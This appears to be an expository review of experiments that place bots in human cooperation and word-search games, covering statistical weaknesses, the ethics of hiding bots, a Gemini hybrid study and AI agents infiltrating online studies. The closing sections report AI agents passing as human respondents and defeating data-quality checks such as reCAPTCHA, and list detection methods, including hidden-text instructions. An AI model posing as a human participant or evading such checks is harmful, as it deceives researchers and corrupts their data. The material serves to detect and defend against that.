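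The evidence that disengaged bots improved cooperation more than having no bots is much stronger than the evidence that they outperformed random bots. Cooperation rose by 19 points with disengaged bots and fell by 29 without bots, and the reported tests imply a P value of about 0.002 for the difference between those changes. The same calculation for disengaged against random bots gives about 0.05, which is borderline.

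Shirado and Christakis report P < 0.001 for both comparisons, from a model of 21,146 individual decisions. The model gives each session its own general level of cooperation but uses one trend over time for all sessions in a condition. Real groups are likely to drift in different directions, since a few early defections can spread through one group and not another. Because decisions within a group are linked, thousands of them from eight groups provide less evidence about the trend than the model implies, so the P values are probably too small. Shirado and Christakis describe their standard errors as clustered, which could help, but don't specify whether by session or by person. Shirado released the data and code in *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (2020), so other researchers could fit a model with a separate trend for each session.

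Shirado and Christakis list several limitations. They did not test other payoffs, group sizes or network shapes, or vary how accurate the bots' information was. People could not cooperate with one neighbor and defect on another, as they can in most of life. They also warn that bots that connect a person's neighbors to one another could encourage groupthink and echo chambers.

### Google DeepMind's planners

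The closest study to a replication had a weaker result. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used the same payoffs and groups of 16, but replaced the bots with a planner, a program that saw the whole network and recommended ties to make or cut. One of the planners followed a rule based on the 2020 study, first separating defectors from cooperators and then connecting cooperators to one another. Cooperation started at an average of 69.5% across all conditions. It still declined in the 11 groups with this planner, ending at 61.2%, compared with 57.0% in groups given random recommendations and 42.8% in networks that never changed.

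This could be because McKee and colleagues' games lasted 15 rounds instead of 30 and had no bots that cooperated every time. But one would also expect their result if the eight disengaged groups of 2020 had been somewhat lucky.

McKee and colleagues also trained a neural network to act as the planner, by trial and error with simulated players. Groups of people with this planner ended at 77.7% cooperation. Early in the game, the planner often recommended ties between defectors and cooperators, but later it increasingly recommended cutting them. It almost always recommended cutting ties between two defectors. Defectors ended up with a few neighbors, nearly all of them cooperators. A simple rule that imitated this behavior worked about as well in 14 further groups.

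These groups did not split into clusters of cooperators and defectors, and cooperators never earned more than defectors on average. The mechanism Shirado and Christakis propose is therefore not the only way to raise cooperation. McKee and colleagues' result still fits the 2020 finding about neighbors, because a defector with few neighbors, most of them cooperating, is in the position where people are most likely to cooperate.

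### Hiding and labeling bots

In most of the 2020 sessions, participants did not know that there were bots, which appeared under random names such as "j2", as people did. In eight more sessions with disengaged bots, Shirado and Christakis told participants about the bots and marked both the bots and their rewiring offers. They conclude that this did not undermine the bots' effect, but their evidence is a graph of cooperation in the labeled and unlabeled sessions, without a test of the difference. As with the labeled bots of 2017, there were too few sessions to rule out a moderate reduction in the effect.

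Researchers hide bots so that people's opinions of bots don't affect the results. If people knew a bot had joined and the group then cooperated less, the cause could be either what the bot did or what people think of bots. Hiding the bot is especially useful when it stands in for a person, such as a reformer who advises others to drop defectors. Other laboratories also hide bots. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) mixed 15 people with 15 programs modeled on human players and did not tell the people that programs were playing.

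The ethical objection is that people can't consent to something they don't know about. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) argues that the people who deal with machines must decide whether machines may hide what they are, since anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. In Nature Middle East's coverage of the study (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped that "we default to a right to know in most situations".

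Researchers usually reply that the deception is minor and that they can explain it afterward. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told some participants that a programmed partner was a person. They explained this at the end and based everyone's bonus on a round with a real partner. They cite earlier work which found that deceiving people in one study doesn't spoil their behavior in others. Participants in the 2020 experiment lost little money through the concealment, because a bot that always cooperated gave its neighbor 10 cents a round and cost that neighbor at most 5. Shirado and Christakis mention consent and approval by Yale's ethics committee, but they don't mention explaining the concealment to participants afterward.

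Experimenters could also tell everyone at the start that some players may be bots, without saying which. This seems the fairest compromise for experiments like these, although it might make participants suspicious of one another.

There is also a methodological objection that results with hidden bots may not hold when people know about them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tested this with 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of a two-player cooperation game. Half had a human partner and half had a bot that learned as it played. In each half, some participants were told the truth about their partner and the rest were misinformed. Bots that people believed were human got more cooperation than real humans did. Telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if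 they treated the bot like a human made no difference.

Harrell and Traeger found that the effect can outlast the game with the bot. In two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people, participants played ten rounds with a programmed partner, described as either a bot or a person, and then ten with a real person. Those who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with that partner and with the person who came next. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to doubt that the second partner was human, which could explain the result. In the second experiment, this difference in suspicion disappeared, but a smaller drop in cooperation remained. It may be possible to reduce the bias, since Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* that these incentives help people get past it.

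These studies seem to conflict with the labeled sessions of 2020, but they used two-player games, in which someone who doesn't care about a bot can defect on it without hurting anyone else. In the 2020 game, a player had to treat all her neighbors alike, so she could not defect on the bot without also defecting on four or five people. The disengaged bots' offers also concerned her ties to other people, and a chance to drop a defector is just as useful whether a bot or a person offers it. Labels might matter much more in a network where people could treat each neighbor differently.

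The sharing game with stingy bots allowed that, since players decided separately how much to give each neighbor. Shirado and colleagues ran 32 more sessions of it with labeled bots and found no significant difference in wealth or satisfaction. With stingy bots, average satisfaction was 1.05 with labels and 1.10 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out labels eliminating the entire half-point gain from a stingy bot in the middle of the line. Prejudice against machines is also unlikely to affect how people treat a stingy bot, since they soon stop giving to a neighbor who gives them nothing, whether or not they know it is a bot.

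## The 2024 word-search experiment and later tests with language models

In the color-matching and cooperation games, players chose between two or three options. Many groups have to think of the options themselves, which is harder. Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, tested whether simple bots can help groups do this. They recruited 1,875 people on Mechanical Turk, in 125 groups of 15, to search for a hidden word in a game on Breadboard. People guessed better on average in a network than alone, but the evidence that the bots helped is weak.

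### The game

Each game had a target noun worth 20,000 points, drawn from 18 fairly obscure words such as "shoehorn" and "fratricide". The game ranked 20,000 common English nouns by how close they were in meaning to the target. The closest was worth 19,999 points and the most distant was worth one. (The screen multiplied all the points in a game by a random number between 1 and 3, so players could not tell how near they were to the maximum.)

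Ueshima and colleagues measured how close words were in meaning using word2vec, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two words with vectors u and v is u·v / (|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the words have little to do with each other.

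Each game lasted 25 rounds. In each round, players had seven seconds to type a noun, and then saw how many points it was worth, what their neighbors had just typed, and the best noun they or their neighbors had found so far. The bonus, up to $11 over five games, depended on the best noun anyone in the group found, so nobody gained by keeping a good word from the others.

Each group played one game with all ties removed, so that everyone searched alone. It played another as a network of people and three more with bots, using a different kind of bot each time.

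### What the bots did

In each game with bots, two bots joined the 15 people. One had seven human neighbors and the other had four, with none in common. After each round, each bot picked one of its neighbors' words and sent it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbors. This carried people's ideas between distant parts of the network. The bots never came up with words themselves. Ueshima and colleagues did not tell participants which neighbors were bots.

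Random bots picked any of their neighbors' words. Most-similar bots picked the word with the highest average similarity to the others, and least-similar bots picked the one with the lowest. Suppose a bot's neighbors have typed "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk":

| | cat | dog | rat | desk | Average with the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| dog | 0.76 | | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
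| rat | 0.53 | 0.44 | | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| desk | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | | 0.11 |

A most-similar bot passes on "cat", and a least-similar bot passes on "desk".

A most-similar bot has no access to the target and doesn't use the points, but it may still tend to pass on good words. If several people are getting close to the target, their words will resemble one another, while bad guesses will be scattered. A least-similar bot could help a group that has settled on the wrong topic too early.

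The most-similar and least-similar bots measured similarity with the same word2vec data that determined the points, an advantage that a helper outside the experiment would lack. A company looking for a new product, for example, has no measure of similarity between ideas that tracks their value so closely. Ueshima and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative of a bot that passes on its neighbors' highest-scoring word, so it is unclear whether similarity is a good criterion for a bot to use.

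### Decoys

A group can also get stuck on a good word that isn't the best one. To create this risk, Ueshima and colleagues gave extra points to a decoy noun, far in meaning from the target, and to nouns similar in meaning to the decoy. The decoy was always worth less than the target, but players who followed rising scores toward it would reach a point where every nearby word scored lower.

Decoys could be tall or short, depending on how many points they were worth, and wide or narrow, depending on how many nearby nouns got extra points. Including the version with no decoy, there were five landscapes, and 25 groups played in each. A wide decoy raised the rank of 12,000 of the 20,000 nouns.

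Wider decoys made the game harder, while the decoys' height mattered less. With wide decoys, players who had just found a high-scoring word were less likely to try a similar one next, probably because so many unrelated words scored highly that players could no longer tell which topic was promising.

### The results

The main measure was how similar a group's guesses were to the target, averaged over all players and rounds. Playing alone lowered this similarity by 0.70 standard deviations compared with playing in a network of people (95% interval 0.33 to 1.10). None of the three kinds of bot had a main effect.

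The most-similar bots did show an interaction with the easier landscapes. The estimate was 0.56 for landscapes without decoys (95% interval 0.05 to 1.07), 0.50 for those with tall, narrow decoys (0.00 to 1.03) and 0.44 for those with short, narrow decoys (−0.08 to 0.97).

An interaction is a difference between two differences. The 0.56 means that the performance of groups with most-similar bots, relative to groups without bots, was 0.56 standard deviations higher without decoys than with short, wide decoys, the model's baseline. Some of this could come from the bots slightly hurting performance in the baseline landscape. Ueshima and colleagues write that, without decoys, groups with any kind of bot were statistically indistinguishable from groups of people alone. In their abstract, they describe performance as "superior" when groups with most-similar bots face an easy search, which goes further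 than this evidence.

The interaction could also be due to chance. The model compares three kinds of bot across four landscapes with the baseline, giving 12 interactions, and only one 95% interval clearly excludes zero. If the 12 estimates were independent and the bots had no effect, at least one interval would exclude zero about 46% of the time. The estimates for all three easier landscapes are in the same direction, but that could also be chance, because they share a baseline and a few unlucky games with short, wide decoys would raise all three.

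The bots' benefit also disappears for the best guess in each game, the measure that determined players' pay. Ueshima and colleagues found no significant interaction on this measure, and even people searching alone did not do significantly worse than people in networks. A higher average means that more people were looking in the right area, which may be useful, but not that the group found a better word.

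Ueshima and colleagues preregistered the study in January 2023. The plan included their main analyses of group performance, the words the bots passed on, and whether groups drifted toward the decoy, so they did not choose these analyses after seeing which ones worked. Their other analyses were exploratory. They departed from the plan once, recruiting 25 more groups for the tall, wide landscape after an initial look at the data, but the main results use only the original 125 groups.

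The preregistered analysis of the bots' words gives some support to the proposed mechanism. Most-similar bots passed on words closer to the target than least-similar bots did, and this advantage was 0.81 to 0.85 standard deviations larger in the three easier landscapes than with tall, wide decoys. There was no sign that most-similar bots pulled groups toward the decoy. All three kinds of bot added the same number of ties to the network, so the ties alone can't explain a benefit specific to most-similar bots.

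In an exploratory analysis, how well people did alone was only weakly correlated with how well they did in the social games (0.18 to 0.23), while their results in different social games were more strongly correlated with each other (0.38 to 0.54). Ueshima and colleagues suggest that being creative alone and being creative in a group may be separate traits. But each person played all the social games with the same 14 others, so having good companions could explain part of the higher correlation.

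### Why they used simple bots

By the time of the study, language models could have played this game. Ueshima and colleagues say they used simple bots because they wanted full control over how the bots intervened, wanted to be able to interpret what the bots were doing, and were studying human creativity rather than the abilities of AI. Since every word the bots passed on came from a person, any improvement had to come from how people's ideas moved around the group. A language model would have added its own ideas, and the researchers would have had to separate its contribution from its effect on people.

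### A version with Gemini

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), Li, Marjieh and colleagues adapted the task to include a language model. They recruited 503 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the AI player. Most of the target words were more familiar, such as "door", "river" and "compass".

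Each game was a chain of ten rounds. In each round, one player made ten guesses and saw a score after each. The best guess and its score went to the next player as a hint. In one condition, a different person played each round. In others, one person or Gemini played all ten rounds. In the hybrid condition, the software randomly assigned each round to a person or Gemini. Li and colleagues did not tell people that some guesses might come from AI.

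The score was the cosine similarity between the guess and the target, multiplied by about 202. Li and colleagues averaged each round's best score across all rounds. Hybrid groups had the highest average, 87.76, and Gemini alone had the lowest, 65.25. Chains of different people scored in between, above people who played all ten rounds alone.

However, people in hybrid groups did not individually score significantly better than people in all-human chains (P = 0.392), and the estimated difference was tiny. Since people and Gemini each played about half of the hybrid rounds, the hybrid groups' lead must have come mainly from Gemini's rounds. Gemini did much better with hints from people than with its own. On its own, it nearly always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint was bad, and only 37% of the words in a typical game were unique. A person's guess could move it to a better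 area, where searching nearby became useful.

The hybrid groups led in the early and middle rounds, but the all-human chains caught up by rounds nine and ten. The early lead counts toward an average over all rounds, so a team that cared only about its final answer might have gained little from including Gemini.

Li and colleagues then tested whether any mixture of different players would do as well. Groups that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.83, better than either model alone but well below the hybrids with people. Giving Gemini the full history of guesses, letting it pass on written advice or making its output more random did not help significantly. The statistical tests comparing these conditions treat about 2,000 rounds as independent, although rounds in the same game depend on one another. The gap between hybrid groups and Gemini alone would probably remain significant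 in a stricter test that counted each game as one observation, but the smaller gap between hybrid and all-human groups needs to be checked with such a test.

This experiment is not a replication of the 2024 study. Its players took turns in a chain instead of guessing at the same time in a network. It used different words and no decoys, and it measured the best guess in each round instead of the average of all guesses. The 2024 bots joined a full group of people and passed on those people's words, while Gemini took people's places and made its own guesses. The success of Gemini's hybrid groups is therefore weak evidence about whether most-similar bots work.

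Li and colleagues argue that the 2017 and 2024 experiments "do not study realistic AI systems". This criticism is fair if the question is what happens when people work with the AI they use today, which does not simply repeat the most typical word. It is less convincing given the experiments' purpose, which required bots whose rules the researchers knew exactly. Li and colleagues could change Gemini's instructions or randomness, but they had to infer its strategy by using another language model to classify its guesses. Results with a particular model can also become outdated when a new one searches differently, whereas a simple rule stays the same. Both kinds of experiment are useful, but a study that put simple bots and language models into the same game would be better than either.

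### Platforms for language-model players

Li and colleagues used PsyNet, a Python framework for running large online experiments. Empirica, the Breadboard competitor that Almaatouq and colleagues introduced, also accepts both people and programs as players. Researchers write Empirica games in JavaScript and can design anything a web browser can display. They can also run the whole experiment with simulated players to find errors before recruiting anyone.

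*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google platform built with language models in mind. Researchers can set up a group chat, vote or survey without writing code, and add a language model as a participant or as a mediator who guides the discussion. The models at first replied to nearly every chat message, and faster models dominated the conversation, problems that don't arise when participants only click buttons. The platform now lets a model decide whether to reply and gives it a typing speed in words per minute, similar to the delay in Breadboard's sample bot.

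Deliberate Lab also lets researchers watch sessions live, send attention checks and replace people who have stopped responding. In its first year, researchers created 597 experiments from 88 accounts, with 9,195 participant entries. Participants passed 395 of 527 attention checks, so absent or distracted people are still a problem. Qian and colleagues say that Empirica and oTree were not designed to support language models directly. Breadboard's manual predates these models.

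### Undetected AI among the participants

Ueshima and colleagues added their own bots to the game but had to keep other people's bots out. They used tutorial questions, attention checks and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that tries to distinguish people from programs. Language models that can operate a web browser on their own, known as AI agents, can now pass many such checks. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports building one that passed 99.8% of data quality checks in 6,000 trials.

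*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) examines how many agents are doing this, using 12 tests given to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to respondents from seven online platforms. The five most effective tests used typing patterns, instructions in invisible text, questions that a machine can answer but most people can't, and reCAPTCHA. Ordinary attention checks were not among them. At least one of the five tests was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some who failed online may have been people who pasted in text.

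In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and that outside researchers can't use its detection tool, so the low figures for Prolific need independent support.

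Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 tasks they had submitted. They found help from ChatGPT in only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher because many of these workers also used other AI services. AI use seems much more common on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected over 80% of 49 respondents there of using a language model in the summer of 2025, compared with under 10% on Prolific.

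The sessions of the 2017 and 2020 experiments took place between 2015 and 2018, before chatbots of this kind were available. Chatbots could more easily have affected the word-search experiment, which Ueshima and colleagues preregistered after ChatGPT's release. But seven seconds a round leaves little time to consult a chatbot by hand, so the main risk would be a fully automated player.

All three experiments recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A notice on its website set September 30, 2026, as the date of its permanent closure, and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) says that Amazon gave no specific reason. Anyone repeating the experiments will need to recruit elsewhere, but Breadboard's built-in recruiting was made for Mechanical Turk.

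Group experiments are more vulnerable to AI participants than surveys are, because one AI participant can affect everyone else in its group. If 1% of participants are AI and they join groups at random, about 14% of 15-person groups will include at least one. If 6% are AI, about 60% of groups will.

Random assignment would spread these players evenly across conditions, so they would not by themselves create a difference between human and hybrid groups. But they would change what the difference means, because the "human" groups would already be hybrid. If the first AI player in a group provides most of the benefit, the experiment would underestimate how much the researchers' bots help.

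The error could also go the other way. Gemini's guesses in Li and colleagues' experiment tended to stay close together. A few players like Gemini in the 2024 game would produce a cluster of similar words, which a most-similar bot would pick out and spread. The researchers would then think the bot was spreading people's ideas when it was spreading a language model's.

People tend to cooperate less when they think a partner is a bot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that strict screening could make participants more suspicious.

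No single safeguard is enough. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), an earlier version of the same article, describes a survey in which reCAPTCHA stopped 0.2% of participants and an instruction in invisible text caught 1.6%. Some participants who passed both still gave identical nonsensical answers. Recording keystrokes and using puzzles that are easy for people also help. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people recruited through Prolific solved a short visual test in about 11 seconds on average.

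Survey researchers can delete a suspicious response afterward, but in a network game the other players have already reacted to it, so researchers may have to discard the whole session. Screening people before the game is therefore better. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026), Celebi, Exley and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a first study, then inviting only the participants who gave good data to take part in the main one.
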